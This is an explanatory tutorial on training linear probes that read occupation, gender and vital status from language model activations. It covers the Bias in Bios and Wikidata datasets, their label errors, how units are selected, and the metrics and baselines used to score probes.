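# Probing language models for occupation, vital status and gender in biographical text

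## What it means to read a person's attributes from a model's activations

A language model turns text into numbers, called activations, before it produces any output, and some of these numbers contain information about the people the text describes. To find this information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict a label already attached to each text. The probe is usually a logistic regression. For texts about people, labels with ready-made datasets include occupation, gender and vital status (whether the person is alive or dead).

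Take an invented biography:

> Marta Ellingsen was a nurse in Bergen. She trained at the city hospital in 1931 and ran its children's ward for twenty years.

A reader gets the occupation from the first sentence and the gender from "She". The text doesn't state whether Ellingsen is alive, but anyone who trained in 1931 would be well over a hundred by now, so she is almost certainly dead. The occupation is harder to infer without the first sentence. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) withheld the opening sentence, which names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. For Ellingsen, the remaining words "hospital" and "ward" point to medicine, but "physician" fits them about as well as "nurse", and a classifier might choose between them based on the word "She".

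### From the text to the probe

The model first splits the biography into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rare surname like Ellingsen would probably become two or three. Each token gets a starting vector, and the vector then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running sum called the residual stream. Leaving aside some rescaling, the vector at layer ℓ is

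h_ℓ = h_0 + the attention and feed-forward outputs of layers 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the starting vector. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. Pythia 6.9B, the largest of the seven open models that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, probed, has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Models of this kind work from left to right, so the activation at the final word "years" can hold something of "She", "hospital" and "1931", while the activation at "Marta" can hold none of them.

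The researcher picks a layer and a token (or averages over the tokens), copies out the activation a, and computes

p = sigmoid(w·a + b), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in a, and w·a is the sum of each weight times its number. The constant b shifts the total up or down. If w·a is 2.1 for Ellingsen and b is −0.6, the total is 1.5 and p, the estimated probability that she is a nurse, is about 0.82. Training adjusts w and b over many labelled biographies until p is high for the nurses and low for everyone else. Training does not change the language model. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

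### Neurons, features and latents

A probe can read a layer's neurons instead of the residual stream. The feed-forward part of a layer expands its input into a wider vector, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and projects the result back down. A neuron is one number in that wider vector, read after the nonlinear step. Pythia 6.9B has 16,384 neurons per layer and 524,288 in all. Gurnee and colleagues use the word only for these numbers because the nonlinearity acts on each one alone, which gives a single neuron some chance of being meaningful by itself. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are not special in this way, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and leave the model's behaviour essentially unchanged.

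Researchers define "feature" in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being a politician. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it more strictly, as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. Most researchers who use the word share the idea that a model encodes a feature as a direction. The reasoning is that layers mostly do linear algebra, so a later layer can pick up a property with little computation by projecting onto its direction. Barez and colleagues treat this idea as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

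Directions matter because a model may have far more features than dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so each interferes a little with others. For example, Gurnee and colleagues think GPT-3 probably holds facts about more named individuals than it has neurons (about five million). If so, many neurons must respond to several unrelated things, and researchers have repeatedly found neurons that do. But Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can also arise without superposition, which remains a hypothesis for large models.

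Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to pull the overlapping features apart. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that takes in an activation h, converts it into a much longer list z in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds h from z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where D is the part that does the rebuilding. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of z is a latent, with its own direction in activation space. No labels enter the training, so latents arrive nameless, and someone has to inspect the texts that switch a latent on and guess what it stands for.

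### Four claims that a high score might support

Suppose a probe for "nurse" classifies 95% of unseen biographies correctly. People have taken scores like that to support quite different claims:

1. The text contains the information.
2. A linear probe can recover the information from the activations.
3. The model has a feature that tracks the category.
4. The model uses that feature in producing its output.

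Each is a stronger claim than the one before it, and the probe's score alone does not show how many of them are justified. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this difficulty to the set-up, because the model and the probe are trained separately and the probe's result is not connected to the task the model was built for.

**The text contains the information.** This is a fact about biographies and doesn't depend on a language model. We can check it by training a classifier that sees only which words occur. If that classifier also reaches 95%, we learn little about the model from the probe's score. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) raises the same concern in theoretical terms. A model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, which cannot add information about a label, so the activations hold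 at most as much information about the label as the text does. Under the mild assumption that no two inputs share an activation, they hold exactly as much.

In the technical sense used here, a text can "contain" information about a person that it doesn't state. For example, the name of a famous dead composer contains the information that the composer is dead, because the name identifies the person, even if the passage never mentions a death. Only a system that has stored the fact of the composer's death can use this information.

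**A linear probe can recover the attribute.** If the text already contains the information, its amount is not in doubt, but the model's processing can change how easily a simple classifier extracts it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate of the information present. That follows if the goal is to measure the amount of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) formalizes ease of extraction by measuring information relative to a learner who has seen limited data. By that measure, processing can increase information, which fits the common observation that activations are more useful than raw text.

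So it makes sense to restrict the probe to a linear one. The probe has to do well on unseen texts and beat both simple word counts and the same probe trained on a randomly initialised model. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) goes further and measures what activations offer beyond a chosen baseline, such as the identity of the words. A low score doesn't prove that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that a linear probe misses.

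A successful probe for a category may have found a feature that tracks the category, or one that tracks a correlated property. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If every example is a person's name, the probe may find a direction for political content in general, which would respond just as well to "The Democratic Party". If the negative examples are random tokens, it may find a direction for people in general. The remedy is to choose negative examples that separate the category from its likely correlates.

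A linear probe may also construct a category that the model doesn't represent as a single feature. If a model has separate directions for living people, women and soccer players, the probe could add them together and appear to find a feature for living female soccer players. Similarly, a probe could identify nurses fairly well by combining a hospital direction with a female one. Showing that the model has a nurse feature therefore requires testing the probe on cases where working in a hospital, being female and being a nurse don't all go together, such as male nurses, female surgeons and hospital administrators.

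To show that a model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the effect on the output. One method is ablation, which sets a neuron or direction to zero or to its average value. Probing alone isn't enough, because the model may not use the information a probe recovers. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that probes can reliably recover a linguistic property from models that cannot use it for their task.

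A probe can read information from directions that matter little to the model's output. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), models did their bracket task almost as well after the directions from which probes could read nesting depth and distance were removed. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) compared the sparse-autoencoder latents most aligned with a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with those that drive the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Ablating latents that appeared in both rankings flipped the output up to 27% of the time, against 6% for latents that appeared only in the probe's ranking and 1% for random ones.

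There is little early evidence that language models use the information about gender, occupation and vital status found in their activations. Gurnee and colleagues ablated single neurons that tracked these attributes and saw very little effect when they prompted the model to classify people by them. The model could still use the information, because it may have worked out the attribute before those neurons, or other neurons may carry it too.

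Some writers hold that a system represents information only if it uses that information. Harding's 2023 proposal, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), requires that the system use the information to perform a given task. The later paper has a closely related condition but objects that tying it to particular tasks makes attributions of representation less general. Probing reports should name the output for which the model uses the information, because a model may use Ellingsen's gender to choose the next pronoun but not to answer a question about where she worked.

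How many of the four claims one needs depends on what the probe is for. Barez and colleagues list auditing for sensitive information among the proper uses of probes. An auditor who wants to know whether gender can be recovered from a company's stored activations needs only a probe that recovers it.

### Why occupation, gender and vital status behave differently

A nurse's biography usually mentions patients and wards, and an architect's mentions buildings, so a classifier can predict occupation well from topic alone. This makes a high score hard to interpret, because the classifier may be detecting that the person is a nurse or only that the text is about hospitals. In any natural sample, both are true of most of the same biographies, so only a minority of cases can distinguish between them.

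Gender is indicated mostly by a few words. English pronouns state it directly and first names usually reveal it, so a probe can score very well by detecting "she". Deleting these words, called scrubbing, makes gender much harder to predict but doesn't remove all the information about it. On scrubbed biographies balanced by occupation and gender, where guessing gives 50%, De-Arteaga and colleagues still predicted gender with 65.5% accuracy from word occurrence and 68.2% with a recurrent neural network. Remaining words such as "husband" and "mother" accounted for part of this accuracy.

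Some texts mark vital status with a date of death or the phrase "the late", but most leave the reader to infer it. Tense is a poor guide, since "was a nurse" also describes a woman who retired last year, and a web page may keep using the present tense long after its subject has died. Dates are a better guide, as 1931 is for Ellingsen, but a probe that relies on them may only be detecting the period the text is about. The remaining possibility is that the model stored the fact in training and retrieves it at the name. Vital status is also the only one of the three attributes whose label eventually changes for everyone, while a model's training text stops at a fixed date. A high score on vital status could therefore be the most informative about the model, if the researcher can rule out dates as the explanation.

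### Two families of task, and why the labels matter

Some probing experiments use whole biographies. The *Bias in Bios* dataset contains 397,340 biographies from the web. Each describes one person and is labeled with one of 28 occupations and a gender inferred from the text. Nearly everything in a biography concerns its subject, who is usually obscure, so a probe mostly tests how a model combines evidence from the text.

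The other family uses passages that stop at a person's name. Gurnee and colleagues took names and facts from Wikidata, a public database, found the names in ordinary documents, and cut each passage so that the name came last. They probed only the surname tokens, because first names reveal gender. The preceding text may be about something else. If it reads "the committee also heard from" and then a name, any information about whether that person is alive has to come from the name. A probe that succeeds on such passages is more likely to be detecting recalled facts, though the preceding text can still contain hints.

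Tasks like these also help interpretability researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder can return thousands or even millions of latents, and there is no list of the model's real features to check them against. A person's occupation, at least, is known in advance. If a sparse autoencoder has separated the model's features well, one might expect a latent that is active for nurses and rarely for anyone else, and researchers can count how often they find such a latent. Gurnee and colleagues argued for large libraries of labelled datasets partly for this purpose, and each dataset can be reused with almost any model. They also warned against assuming that a model divides the world as people do. If a model had one clean feature for hospital staff, its autoencoder would score poorly on a nurse task, and the low score would reflect the choice of category more than the quality of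 the autoencoder.

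## Choosing the texts and the labels

De-Arteaga and colleagues built *Bias in Bios* to study gender bias in automated recruiting, and the way they collected the biographies limits what a probe trained on them can show. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for English lines that begin with two capitalised words (a likely name) followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of occupations. They identified the 28 most frequent titles in a small sample of the archive, then searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for only those titles. The pattern allows extra words before the title, so "is a registered nurse" counts as nurse. They also merged some titles, so an economics professor is labelled as a professor.

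This produced 397,340 biographies. Professors are the largest group, with 118,400, and rappers are the smallest, with 1,406. The texts have a median length of 72 tokens and range from 18 to 194. De-Arteaga and colleagues put 258,370 biographies in the training set, 39,635 in the validation set and 99,335 in the test set, keeping the mix of occupations the same in each.

The occupation label comes from the opening sentence, so the classifier's input excludes that sentence. The gender label comes from the pronouns. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe it as likely self-identified, because people usually write their own web biographies in the third person, but say they cannot be sure who wrote these.

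The search pattern also excludes biographies that open in the past tense. Marta Ellingsen, the invented nurse of the previous section, "was a nurse", so her biography would not have matched. *Bias in Bios* has no label for vital status, and adding one would give few examples of dead people to train on.

### Copies and counts

Microsoft distributes the dataset as code that downloads the web archives and extracts the biographies, which takes about four days on a 64-core machine. Each record holds the whole biography, the length of its opening sentence, the occupation, the gender, and a scrubbed version of the text.

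Ready-made copies save that effort, but they differ from the original. The card for one copy of De-Arteaga and colleagues' data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, lists 257,478 training, 39,642 validation and 99,069 test biographies. That makes 396,189, or 1,151 fewer than the original. According to the card, the shortfall arose because 5,557 biographies had become unavailable, but that is far more than the number missing. The validation set is also seven biographies larger than the original, so this copy can't be the original split with some records deleted. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same number of training biographies as this copy. A difference of 0.3% is unlikely to change a probe's score much. Mixing copies is riskier, because a biography in one copy's training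 set may be in another copy's test set.

The text field in the Hugging Face copy, "hard_text", contains the biography without its opening sentence. It still has first names and pronouns, as Wu and colleagues point out, although it is easy to mistake for the scrubbed version. A gender probe trained on it can succeed by detecting "she", the word used to assign the label.

Cutting the opening sentence doesn't always remove the occupation. In the public copy of De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, one sample biography labeled "nurse" lists "Registered General Nurse" among the subject's qualifications. A researcher who wants to know whether a model infers occupations should delete the job title wherever it occurs, or at least report the score separately for biographies that never mention it.

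Many users also edit or divide the data in their own way. *TaCo* (2023), for example, removed e-mail and web addresses and repeated punctuation, then made a second version without explicit gender words. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, assigned 70% of the biographies to training instead of 65%. Two accuracies reported on Bias in Bios may therefore come from different texts about different people. The original biographies came from Common Crawl, but Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues (2023), in *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural-Network Classifiers*, call them "over 400,000 LinkedIn biographies", perhaps because two of the dataset's original authors worked at LinkedIn.

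Prost and colleagues also published a count of women and men in each occupation, but its two columns appear to be reversed. It lists 289 female and 3,696 male dietitians, and 11,637 female and 2,023 male surgeons. That makes 85% of surgeons women, whereas swapping the columns gives 14.8%, close to the 14.6% that De-Arteaga and colleagues report for their test set. The totals also suggest a reversal, since the "female" column holds 53.9% of all the biographies, which is the share of men on the Hugging Face card. The error probably affects only the headings, because the paper's analysis of word use finds more male-associated words in men's biographies, as expected. Anyone using the counts to build a balanced sample would need to swap the columns first.

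With that correction, women make up about 91% of the nurses, 49% of the physicians and 10% of the rappers. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that one can guess gender from occupation alone with 62% accuracy, and Prost and colleagues' counts give nearly the same figure. A gender probe that scores 62% on the full dataset may therefore have learned only which gender is more common in each occupation. Some groups are also very small. The dataset has only 136 female rappers, so a test set holding a quarter of the data would include about 34 of them, and each additional mistake would lower their true positive rate by about three percentage points.

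### Passages that end in a name

For the Wikidata sets, Gurnee and colleagues used a full export of the database to make a table of people's names and their values for each property, such as gender or occupation. They then searched for those names in the test portion of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. The test portion is kept out of training, so the training text probably included other passages about many of these people but not the ones in the test portion.

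They dropped names that occurred only once, which favours well-known people. They set each remaining passage at 128 tokens, ending with the name. If the name appeared too early in a document to fill that length, they filled the empty positions with padding. The gender and vital-status passages contain about 115 tokens of real text on average. They allowed each name at most three passages per set, so that the probes would detect general knowledge rather than neurons that respond to particular individuals.

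| Set | Passages | Categories | Share of positive examples per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6,000 | female, male | 0.50 |
| Vital status | 6,000 | alive, not alive | 0.50 |
| Occupation | 6,000 | actor, athlete, journalist, politician, researcher, singer | 0.17 |
| Sport | 5,000 | American football, association football, baseball, basketball, ice hockey | 0.20 |
| Political party | 3,000 | Democratic, Republican | 0.50 |

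Each category becomes a one-versus-all task. In the occupation set, the politician task has about 1,000 passages on politicians as positive examples and 5,000 on people from the other five occupations as negative ones. This is much less data than in *Bias in Bios*, and it covers fewer people than passages. Since each name can have up to three passages, the 1,000 positive examples could come from as few as 334 politicians.

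Probing only the surname tokens reduces the influence of first names but doesn't eliminate it, because the activation at the surname can hold information from the first name, as when "Curie" follows "Marie". Some surnames, such as Czech ones ending in "-ová", also indicate gender by themselves. One could measure how much the first name contributes by replacing it with an initial and rerunning the probe.

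Matching names as strings can also pick up strings that don't refer to the person. "George Washington" might be the start of "George Washington Bridge". The passage stops at the name, so the model's input doesn't include "Bridge", and the model may still retrieve facts about the president. But the preceding text could be a traffic report, which makes the example an odd test of whether a passage about a person reveals his occupation.

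### What the negative examples rule out

The negative examples determine which rival explanations a probe's score can rule out. The table below, for Gurnee and colleagues' politician probe, shows how the intended feature and its two rivals would respond.

| Text at the probed token | Politician feature | Political-content feature | Person feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a politician | active | active | active |
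| Name of a singer | inactive | inactive | active |
| "The Democratic Party" | inactive | active | inactive |
| A random word | inactive | inactive | inactive |

If the only negative examples are random words, a probe's score cannot show whether the probe has found a feature for politicians, for people in general or for political content. Adding singers' names as negative examples rules out the person feature, and adding phrases such as "The Democratic Party" rules out the political-content feature. The researcher needs both kinds, but Gurnee and colleagues describe a tension between them because a dataset built to exclude one alternative can easily leave another in place.

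Their own occupation set consists entirely of people's names, so it rules out a probe that only detects people but does little to rule out one that detects political content. The passages make this problem worse, because text that mentions a politician is usually about politics and the activation at the name reflects that text. The journalists in the set help somewhat, since some of them presumably appear in political news. Singers and athletes quoted in election coverage would be better negative examples, and it would also help to include politicians mentioned in passages about other subjects.

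This problem occurred with the sport set. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to track particular kinds of athlete. When they looked at the neurons' average activation on every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of them responded to anything related to the relevant sport, and the supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. The sport set could not have revealed this because every example in it was an athlete's name.

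A probe can also score well despite misclassifying a rare kind of negative example. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a neuron that detects the titles of scientific papers, using random other tokens as negative examples. One neuron separated paper titles from these tokens almost perfectly. In raw text, however, less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles. Section titles were so rare in the random sample that they barely affected the score.

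The same thing can happen with occupations. On the Hugging Face card, attorneys are 8.22% of the biographies and paralegals 0.45%. A probe that labels all attorneys and paralegals, and no one else, as attorneys cannot tell the two jobs apart. Yet it would be right about more than 99% of the biographies, and 95% of the people it labels as attorneys would be attorneys. Drawing equal numbers of negative examples from each of the other 27 occupations would help a little, since one in 27 negative examples would then be a paralegal. Testing the probe on only attorneys and paralegals would expose the failure.

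Researchers can also restrict the task to occupations with similar vocabulary. Hugging Face's *medical-bios* is a subset of 10,000 biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. A probe can't pick out the nurses in it just by detecting medical vocabulary. For 100 of the biographies, the subset also records the words people chose as the reason for the occupation label, which researchers can compare with the words that raise a probe's score.

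However, using only medical biographies can make a probe rely more on gender. In *Bias in Bios*, about 91% of the nurses are women, against 15% of the surgeons. Once medical vocabulary no longer distinguishes the nurses, gender becomes a relatively more useful clue. A dataset of medical biographies therefore needs to be balanced by gender as well.

### Where the labels go wrong

*MultiContrievers* (2024) reports a manual check of 20 random biographies from *Bias in Bios* in which the annotators agreed with every label. This is weak evidence of a low error rate, since a sample of 20 would contain no errors about 12% of the time even if one label in ten were wrong. The check can also miss biographies that fit more than one label, because an annotator can agree that someone is a professor without noticing that "physician" would have been equally correct.

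Many people have several occupations, and *Bias in Bios* records only the one in the matched sentence. The first sample row on Hugging Face is labelled "professor", but the remaining text describes the leader of a software project who is also an adjunct instructor. "Software engineer", another of the 28 occupations, would suit him at least as well. *BIOS_sampled*, an online table of records in the same format, includes a clinical associate professor of neurology who is also labelled "professor". Once her opening sentence is removed, only a quotation from a news story about migraine and pregnancy remains. "Physician" would be a reasonable prediction from that text, but it would be marked wrong.

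The Wikidata occupation set has a similar fault. The shares of positive examples in its six tasks add up to about one, so each passage seems to have a single occupation label. An actor who also sings would then be a negative example in the singer task. If a model represents both facts, a probe that correctly detects the singing is marked wrong. Wikidata can list several occupations for one person, so the simplest fix is to exclude people from the negative examples if any of their listed occupations matches the target.

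Namesakes are a problem mainly for the Wikidata sets. When several entries had the same name, Gurnee and colleagues kept the one with the most properties, as a rough guide to which person is most relevant. This is sensible but will sometimes pick the wrong person. If a local councillor shares a name with a famous footballer who has died, a passage about the councillor would be labelled "athlete" and "not alive". These errors favour probes that go by the name alone, because a probe that picks up the councillor's job from the surrounding text is marked wrong.

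Vital-status labels go out of date. If an actor died after the model's training text ends but before the researchers downloaded Wikidata, the label is "not alive" but the model could not have learned of the death. If the actor died after the download, the label stays "alive", and a newer model trained on the obituaries may represent the actor correctly but be marked wrong. This happens more often as the dataset ages. Storing the date of death instead of a yes-or-no label would largely solve the problem, because researchers could then compute the label as of each model's training cutoff and leave out people who died close to it. But if they treat a missing date of death as a sign of life, they will mislabel people whose deaths Wikidata never recorded.

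Both families of dataset reduce gender to two values. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification erases people who don't fit it. With only "female" and "male" as labels, an experiment also cannot show whether the model represents other genders or how it handles a biography that uses "they". A dataset with more categories may not help much. *MultiContrievers* also used a Wikipedia dataset with non-binary labels, but only about 180 of its 6 million examples had one.

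The same person can appear in both the training and the test set. De-Arteaga and colleagues treated two biographies as duplicates only if the first name, last name and occupation matched and the middle names did not conflict. Someone whom one website calls a psychologist and another calls a professor can therefore appear twice, perhaps with much of the same text. If one version is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the shared text raises a gender probe's accuracy, because both versions have the same gender label, but lowers an occupation probe's accuracy, because the probe has learned to associate that text with the other occupation.

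By design, the Wikidata sets include up to three passages per name. If a researcher randomly assigns 75% of the passages to training, a test passage whose name occurs three times has a 94% chance of sharing that name with at least one training passage. A probe with thousands of weights can then learn that a particular surname goes with "politician" without finding anything that applies to politicians in general. To prevent this, all of a person's passages should go on the same side of the split. Keeping each surname on one side is stricter and probably better, because relatives share surnames and sometimes professions.

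## Training the probe and scoring it against baselines

With the passages labelled and each person on one side of the split, a researcher trains a probe in roughly this order:

1. Run the language model on every passage and save the activations at each layer.
2. Turn each passage's activations into one vector, either by taking a single token or by combining several.
3. Rank the neurons or latents on the training passages and keep the best k. A probe on the whole residual stream skips this step.
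4. Fit a logistic regression to what remains.
5. Compare layers and settings on a validation set of different people, then score the chosen probe once on a test set of people who appear in neither of the other sets.

### Which layer and which token

No one knows in advance which layer makes an attribute easiest to read, so researchers often train a probe at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues did this and reported the highest test score among the layers. That inflates the result slightly, because the highest of many scores is partly due to chance. Suppose no layer of a 32-layer model held any information about vital status, and the layers' errors were independent. The best layer would still score about 53% on 1,500 test passages, and about 60% on 100. Choosing the layer on validation data avoids this inflation, and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose their probes' settings that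 way in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) used one middle layer per model in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. This takes less compute but can miss an attribute that is easier to read at another layer.

The choice of token affects what a score means. The activation at the last token of a surname can contain both information about the person from the model's training and clues from the preceding text, and a probe on that token cannot separate the two. It also cannot detect anything that comes after the name, such as "who died in 1994". If the surname has several tokens, the early ones are less useful, because at "Ell" the model has not yet processed the rest of "Ellingsen".

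Kantamneni and colleagues probe the last token of the text, so that the relevant information has already appeared. This token is the end of the surname in the Wikidata passages, but is more likely to be a full stop in a web biography. The activation there can draw on the entire biography, but it contains the occupation only if the model has carried it forward to that position. A low score may therefore mean that the information is at another token.

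Averaging over all the tokens captures information from anywhere in the text but doesn't show which tokens it came from. Karvonen and colleagues averaged over biographies from *Bias in Bios*, which they cut to 128 tokens. They found that this gave slightly higher accuracy than taking each unit's maximum over the text. Gurnee and colleagues point out that averaging over a French text makes a neuron for French nouns look like a neuron for French. Similarly, a neuron that responds to the word "hospital" can look like a neuron for nurses.

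The average and the maximum can also rank units differently. Suppose that in a 60-token biography, one neuron has an activation of 6 on "hospital" and 0 on every other token, while another has 0.1 on every token. Both average 0.1, but their maxima are 6 and 0.1. The maximum preserves a brief, strong signal that the average dilutes. However, a longer text has more chances to produce a high value, so if professors have longer biographies than rappers, a probe trained on maxima may partly be detecting length.

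### Selecting the units

The simplest way to choose k neurons is to compare each neuron's average activation on the two classes:

s_j = (1/|P|) Σ_{i in P} a_ij − (1/|N|) Σ_{i in N} a_ij

Here P is the set of positive passages, N is the set of negative ones, and a_ij is the activation of neuron j on passage i. A neuron that averages 1.4 on passages about politicians and 0.2 on all others has s_j = 1.2. Ranking by s_j finds only neurons that are more active for the category. Kantamneni and colleagues rank by the absolute value of s_j, which also finds neurons that are less active for it.

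Mean difference ignores how much a neuron's activation varies within each class. A neuron with a difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 10 outranks one with a difference of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, even though the second separates the classes almost perfectly. The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing the variation between classes by the variation within them. Mutual information measures how much knowing a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. One can also train a logistic regression on many neurons with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, and keep the neurons with the largest weights. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best combination of k neurons and, given enough time, proves that no other combination fits the training data better.

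Gurnee and colleagues compared these methods by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that the next part defines:

| Selection method | F1 at k = 1 | F1 at k = 3 | F1 at k = 8 | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 logistic regression | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
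| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

For a single neuron, mean difference does as well as any other method. At k = 8, methods that weigh neurons jointly do slightly better, presumably because mean difference can select several neurons that duplicate one another. These figures are averages over seven models and more than 100 tasks, including grammar and programming languages, using the best layer for each, so they don't show how well one neuron tracks an occupation.

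The comparison also favours mean difference, because Gurnee and colleagues used it to shortlist neurons for the other methods. The shortlist had 1,024 neurons, or 50 for optimal sparse probing, which also often reached its one-minute time limit. A neuron with a small mean difference that was useful only in combination with others was unlikely to be selected. If the random neurons also came from the shortlist, their score of 0.573 is higher than neurons drawn from the entire layer would get.

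### Fitting and testing

In the politician task there are five negative examples for every positive one, so an ordinary logistic regression can keep its error fairly low by giving everyone a low probability. Gurnee and colleagues use balanced class weights, which make each class count for half of the total. In the usual scheme, an example from a class with n_c members out of n gets the weight n/(2n_c). With 1,000 politicians among 6,000 passages, each politician has a weight of 3 and everyone else 0.6. Training then minimises

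−Σ w_i [z_i ln p_i + (1 − z_i) ln(1 − p_i)],

where z_i is 1 for a politician and 0 otherwise, p_i is the probe's estimated probability, and w_i is the weight of the example. Researchers usually add a penalty on large coefficients to limit overfitting.

Balanced weights make the probe find more of the politicians but also raise more false alarms. The probe behaves as if half of all people were politicians, so the odds it gives are about five times too high. Subtracting ln 5, or 1.61, from the constant b roughly corrects this, and turns a p of 0.50 into 0.17. The correction doesn't change how the probe ranks people, but it matters for any score that uses the probabilities themselves.

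Accuracy on the training passages is almost useless for judging a probe. A linear probe with d weights can perfectly separate nearly any labelling of n examples, even a random one, if n is well below 2d and the examples don't lie in special positions. The residual stream of Pythia 6.9B has 4,096 dimensions, so a probe on it can fit random labels for 4,500 training passages without error. A probe on one neuron cannot do this because it has only a weight and a threshold. Gurnee and colleagues tested on held-out data but do not mention splitting the data by person, so recognised names could have raised their scores on the people tasks, more for probes on many neurons than for probes on one.

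### Scores and chance levels

Let TP be the number of politicians whom the probe labels as politicians, FP the number of other people whom it labels as politicians, and FN the number of politicians it misses. Then

precision = TP/(TP + FP), recall = TP/(TP + FN), and F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

Precision is the share of people the probe labels as politicians who really are politicians, and recall is the share of all politicians that it finds. F1 is high only if both are high. High recall with low precision suggests that a neuron tracks something broader than the label, perhaps political content in general, while the reverse suggests that it tracks something narrower, such as American senators.

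F1 depends on the threshold for predicting yes, but AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cross-entropy, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, and lower is better. It penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.001, the loss on that example is 6.9 nats, about ten times the loss for an even guess.

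The chance levels of some of these scores depend on the share of positive examples, r. A classifier that always predicts positive has a recall of 1 and a precision of r, so its F1 is 2r/(1 + r). A classifier that assigns everyone the probability r has a cross-entropy of −r ln r − (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

| | Vital status or gender | Sport | Occupation | Rapper, all of *Bias in Bios* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
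| Share of positive examples | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 0.0035 |
| F1, always yes | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy, always no | 50% | 80% | 83% | 99.6% |
| AUC, guessing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy, guessing the base rate | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

An F1 of 0.70 on vital status is barely better than always answering yes, while the same F1 on an occupation is a large improvement. Cross-entropy is misleading in the opposite direction, because a value of 0.50 is better than guessing on vital status but worse than guessing on an occupation.

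Two probes with the same error rates can have different F1 scores if their test sets contain different shares of positive examples. A probe that finds 80% of the positive examples and wrongly flags 20% of the negative ones has an F1 of 0.80 if half the examples are positive, but 0.57 if a sixth are. A comparison of vital status with occupation should therefore use AUC or test sets with the same share of positive examples. AUC can be misleading for rare categories, however. A probe that finds 95% of the rappers in *Bias in Bios* and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would have a high AUC, but just 6% of the people it flagged would be rappers.

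With balanced weights, a probe that has learned nothing predicts "yes" about half the time rather than always, which gives an F1 of 0.50 on vital status and 0.25 on occupation. The safest way to find the chance level is to train a probe on inputs that carry no information about the labels.

### Baselines and what they rule out

A probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance on the test set. If it doesn't, something has leaked between the training and test sets. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied this check to small models trained on sequence tasks, with ten shuffles for each probe. On one task, where chance is 50%, the average accuracy with shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored almost 100%. The shuffles kept each sequence's labels together. The equivalent for the Wikidata sets is to shuffle labels between people, so that all passages about one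 person get the same random label. If a person's passages appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can memorise the name and beat chance, which reveals a leak that shuffling every passage separately would hide.

Comparing the probe with a shuffled-label baseline shows only whether the real labels are related to the activations. Comparing it with a bag-of-words classifier, which is trained on word counts, shows whether the vocabulary alone accounts for that relation. For passages that end in a name, it is worth running the classifier both with and without the name.

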